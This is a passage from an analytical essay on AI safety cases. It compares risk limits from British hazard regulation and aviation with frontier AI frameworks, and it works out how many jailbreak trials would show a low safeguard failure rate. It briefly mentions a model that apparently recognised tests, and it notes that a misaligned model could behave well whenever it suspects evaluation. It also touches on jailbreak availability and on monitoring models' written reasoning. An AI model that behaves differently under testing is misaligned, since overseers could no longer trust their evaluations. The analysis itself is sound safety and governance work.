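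The figure applies only to a single major industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical units on a site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, and that its criteria are guidelines to apply with common sense. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major accident hazards, states a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when the only concern is the number of people one accident could kill. HSE did not design the figure for AI, and the calculation below uses it only for the sake of the arithmetic.

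California's law and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also use a figure of more than 50 deaths, though neither attaches a yearly limit to it.

Suppose that, without safeguards, people would use a model to cause one such event a year. To reduce the risk to 1 in 5,000 a year, the safeguards must stop all but one in 5,000 (0.02%) of these events.

The company tests this with *n* independent trials, and the safeguards hold every time. If their true failure rate were 0.02%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9998^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, that chance has to be 5% or less, which requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998, or about 15,000 trials. If the safeguards fail once, the company needs about 23,700 trials for the same confidence.

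| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Frequency of the event at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Once in 34 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Once in about 330 years |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | Once in 5,000 years |

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of one event a year, and nobody has good data on the true rate. If people would cause such an event only once a century, the safeguards could fail up to 2% of the time, and about 150 clean trials would be enough. If they would cause ten a year, the company would need about 150,000.

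Defense in depth appears to make a low failure rate much easier to demonstrate. If three independent safeguards each fail slightly less than 6% of the time, all three will fail together only 0.02% of the time, and about 50 trials of each without a failure would support that figure. But this calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If one disguised wording fools both the model and the filter, counting them as two independent safeguards overstates the protection.

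### Why attackers and updates break the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the trials. A similar assumption is often reasonable for machinery, because a fuel leak isn't aimed at the hottest pipe, but attackers look for the weakest point, learn from each failure and share what works. Even after 15,000 failed attempts, someone may find a jailbreak that works nearly every time.

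For this reason, it may be more useful to measure how much of the time a working jailbreak is available. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it forecast that one would be available one day in every five to ten, or less often. A safeguard that is down one day in ten fails 500 times too often by the standard in the example. If this is still safe, as Anthropic argues, the main reason is that a biological attacker would need much longer than a day. A good safety case would show how much its conclusion depends on that claim and make the claim the subject of the next study.

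Trial results also apply to a particular model with particular safeguards. After an update, the company has to repeat the tests or argue that the old results still apply. Aircraft makers face the same problem when they change a part, but they don't do that every few weeks. Astra also sometimes seemed to recognize when it was being tested, which an aircraft can't do. If a model can recognize tests, even 15,000 clean trials might show only that a misaligned model behaves well when it suspects one.

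Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with AI for related reasons, but they don't conclude that safety cases are useless. Airlines trust an engine because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design and testing confirmed them, not merely because the test planes didn't crash. An AI company could likewise use evidence about what it left out of the training data, how it trained the model to refuse, and whom it allows to use the model. Such evidence is harder to turn into a percentage, but a new jailbreak is less likely to invalidate all of it at once.

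### AI safety cases so far

Two papers from 2024 brought the method into AI. Clymer and colleagues, as Feakins and colleagues quote them, defined a safety case as a rationale that a system "is unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting. They focused on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, wanted companies to set up processes for producing and reviewing safety cases. They also wanted governments to support outside reviewers, encourage companies to share their safety cases, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future rules, which would bring AI much closer to the British system.

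*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study that scored the twelve frameworks, describes the usual types of argument. A developer can argue that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. So far companies have relied heavily on the first argument, which becomes harder to defend with each new model.

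Feakins and colleagues think this early work borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. They mainly object that developers build a model first and look for reasons to call it safe afterwards. They also reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that good arguments could eventually become fixed standards, because they think a safety case should suit its own system and change with it. This second objection is fair for how a safety case is argued, but it doesn't apply to the level of risk allowed. Britain's rules let operators make their own arguments, yet the limits on risk hardly change from site to site.

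Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has worked with the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. Anyone assigned to argue that a model is safe will probably notice the favorable evidence first. The Nimrod case supports his worry and is also a strong reason to pay somebody to argue the other side.

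Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment comes closest to a real safety case, and METR's review of it did much of what an independent challenger should do. But the review came months late, and METR had no stated limit to compare the risk with, so it could only judge whether "low" was a fair description of it.

Outsiders have examined single pieces of evidence too. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research looked at OpenAI's evidence that an accident in training hadn't made its models' written reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI. Reviewing one piece of evidence is quicker than reviewing a whole case, and a company could arrange several such reviews before a release.

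OpenAI went further in principle on 28 September 2026, almost four weeks after it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

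According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines cover how the company trains a model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. After the training team writes its case for a run, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate risk estimate. The team must respond, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case.

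The dissenting report is the best idea here. It gives someone the job of attacking the safety case, and Kelly found that often nobody has that job. The attack also comes before the decision. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues dislike that proposal, partly because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Even so, a second document seems worth the effort when the first comes from a team that wants to keep training.

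The individual vetoes are a surprising change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group only advises. However, the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case, but they have no veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them.

Days later, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He thought OpenAI wasn't taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

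Robinson's complaint about speed may be the biggest practical obstacle. Even if a company hires safety engineers, they can't keep a serious safety case up to date when the system changes faster than they can analyze it. OpenAI can still hold back when a test goes badly. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, that same week because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

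### The four questions again

The table applies the four questions from the start to two older industries and to the two most developed attempts at an AI safety case.

| | British major hazard site | Large American aircraft | OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Anthropic's misalignment argument, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company measure? | Risk of death per year | Probability of each catastrophic failure per flight hour | How well training, containment and monitoring work | Models' covert abilities, their alignment, and monitoring |
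| What level passes? | Below HSE's limits, and as low as reasonably practicable | About one in a billion | Whatever every senior reviewer will accept | Anthropic's own rating of "low" |
| Who judges? | The operator, then HSE's inspectors | The manufacturer, then the FAA | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with METR's review later |
| What happens on failure? | The operator reduces the risk or stops | The design doesn't get approval | The run doesn't start, or it stops | Usually no automatic pause |

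OpenAI's guidelines answer the last two questions better than any of the frameworks do, because they let any of several people stop the work and set a definite consequence for a failed case. Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than OpenAI does. Neither company answers the second question clearly enough for a reviewer to apply the answer without asking the company what it meant.

### Would a number be false precision?

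The usual objection, and a serious one, is that a figure such as 1 in 5,000 would make guesswork look like science. In the illustration, the number of trials ranged from 150 to 150,000 depending on a guess that nobody can check, and a company could pick whichever guess suited it. Experts have trouble with such figures even in older industries. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complained that people misunderstand and misapply HSE's targets.

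A company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes that level down. Suppose its experts privately put the yearly chance of a mass attack with the model's help between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. If the company releases the model, it has accepted a yearly risk that might be as high as 1 in 500. Stelling and colleagues likewise argue that a company whose framework states no tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders then find that implicit tolerance hard to examine. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders see when the company weakens it.

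HSE's limit dates back to a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Analysts estimated the risk, Parliament discussed it, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that judgment. The estimates could have been well off, but the limit was a decision about how much danger the government was prepared to let people live with, not a measurement.

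So the objection is strong against exact estimates of AI risk, but it gives little reason not to set a limit, since a company can state how much danger it would accept even when it is quite unsure how dangerous its model is. This fits the compromise proposed by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in which a limit on risk guides the choice of capability thresholds.

Uncertainty should then count against release. If the limit were 1 in 5,000 and experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the company couldn't honestly claim to meet it. It would have to find better evidence, strengthen the safeguards or release the model to fewer people. HSE likewise asks for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly when the harm would be irreversible. A published limit would also give the company a reason to underestimate the risk, so someone outside the company would need to check the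 assumptions behind its estimates before release.
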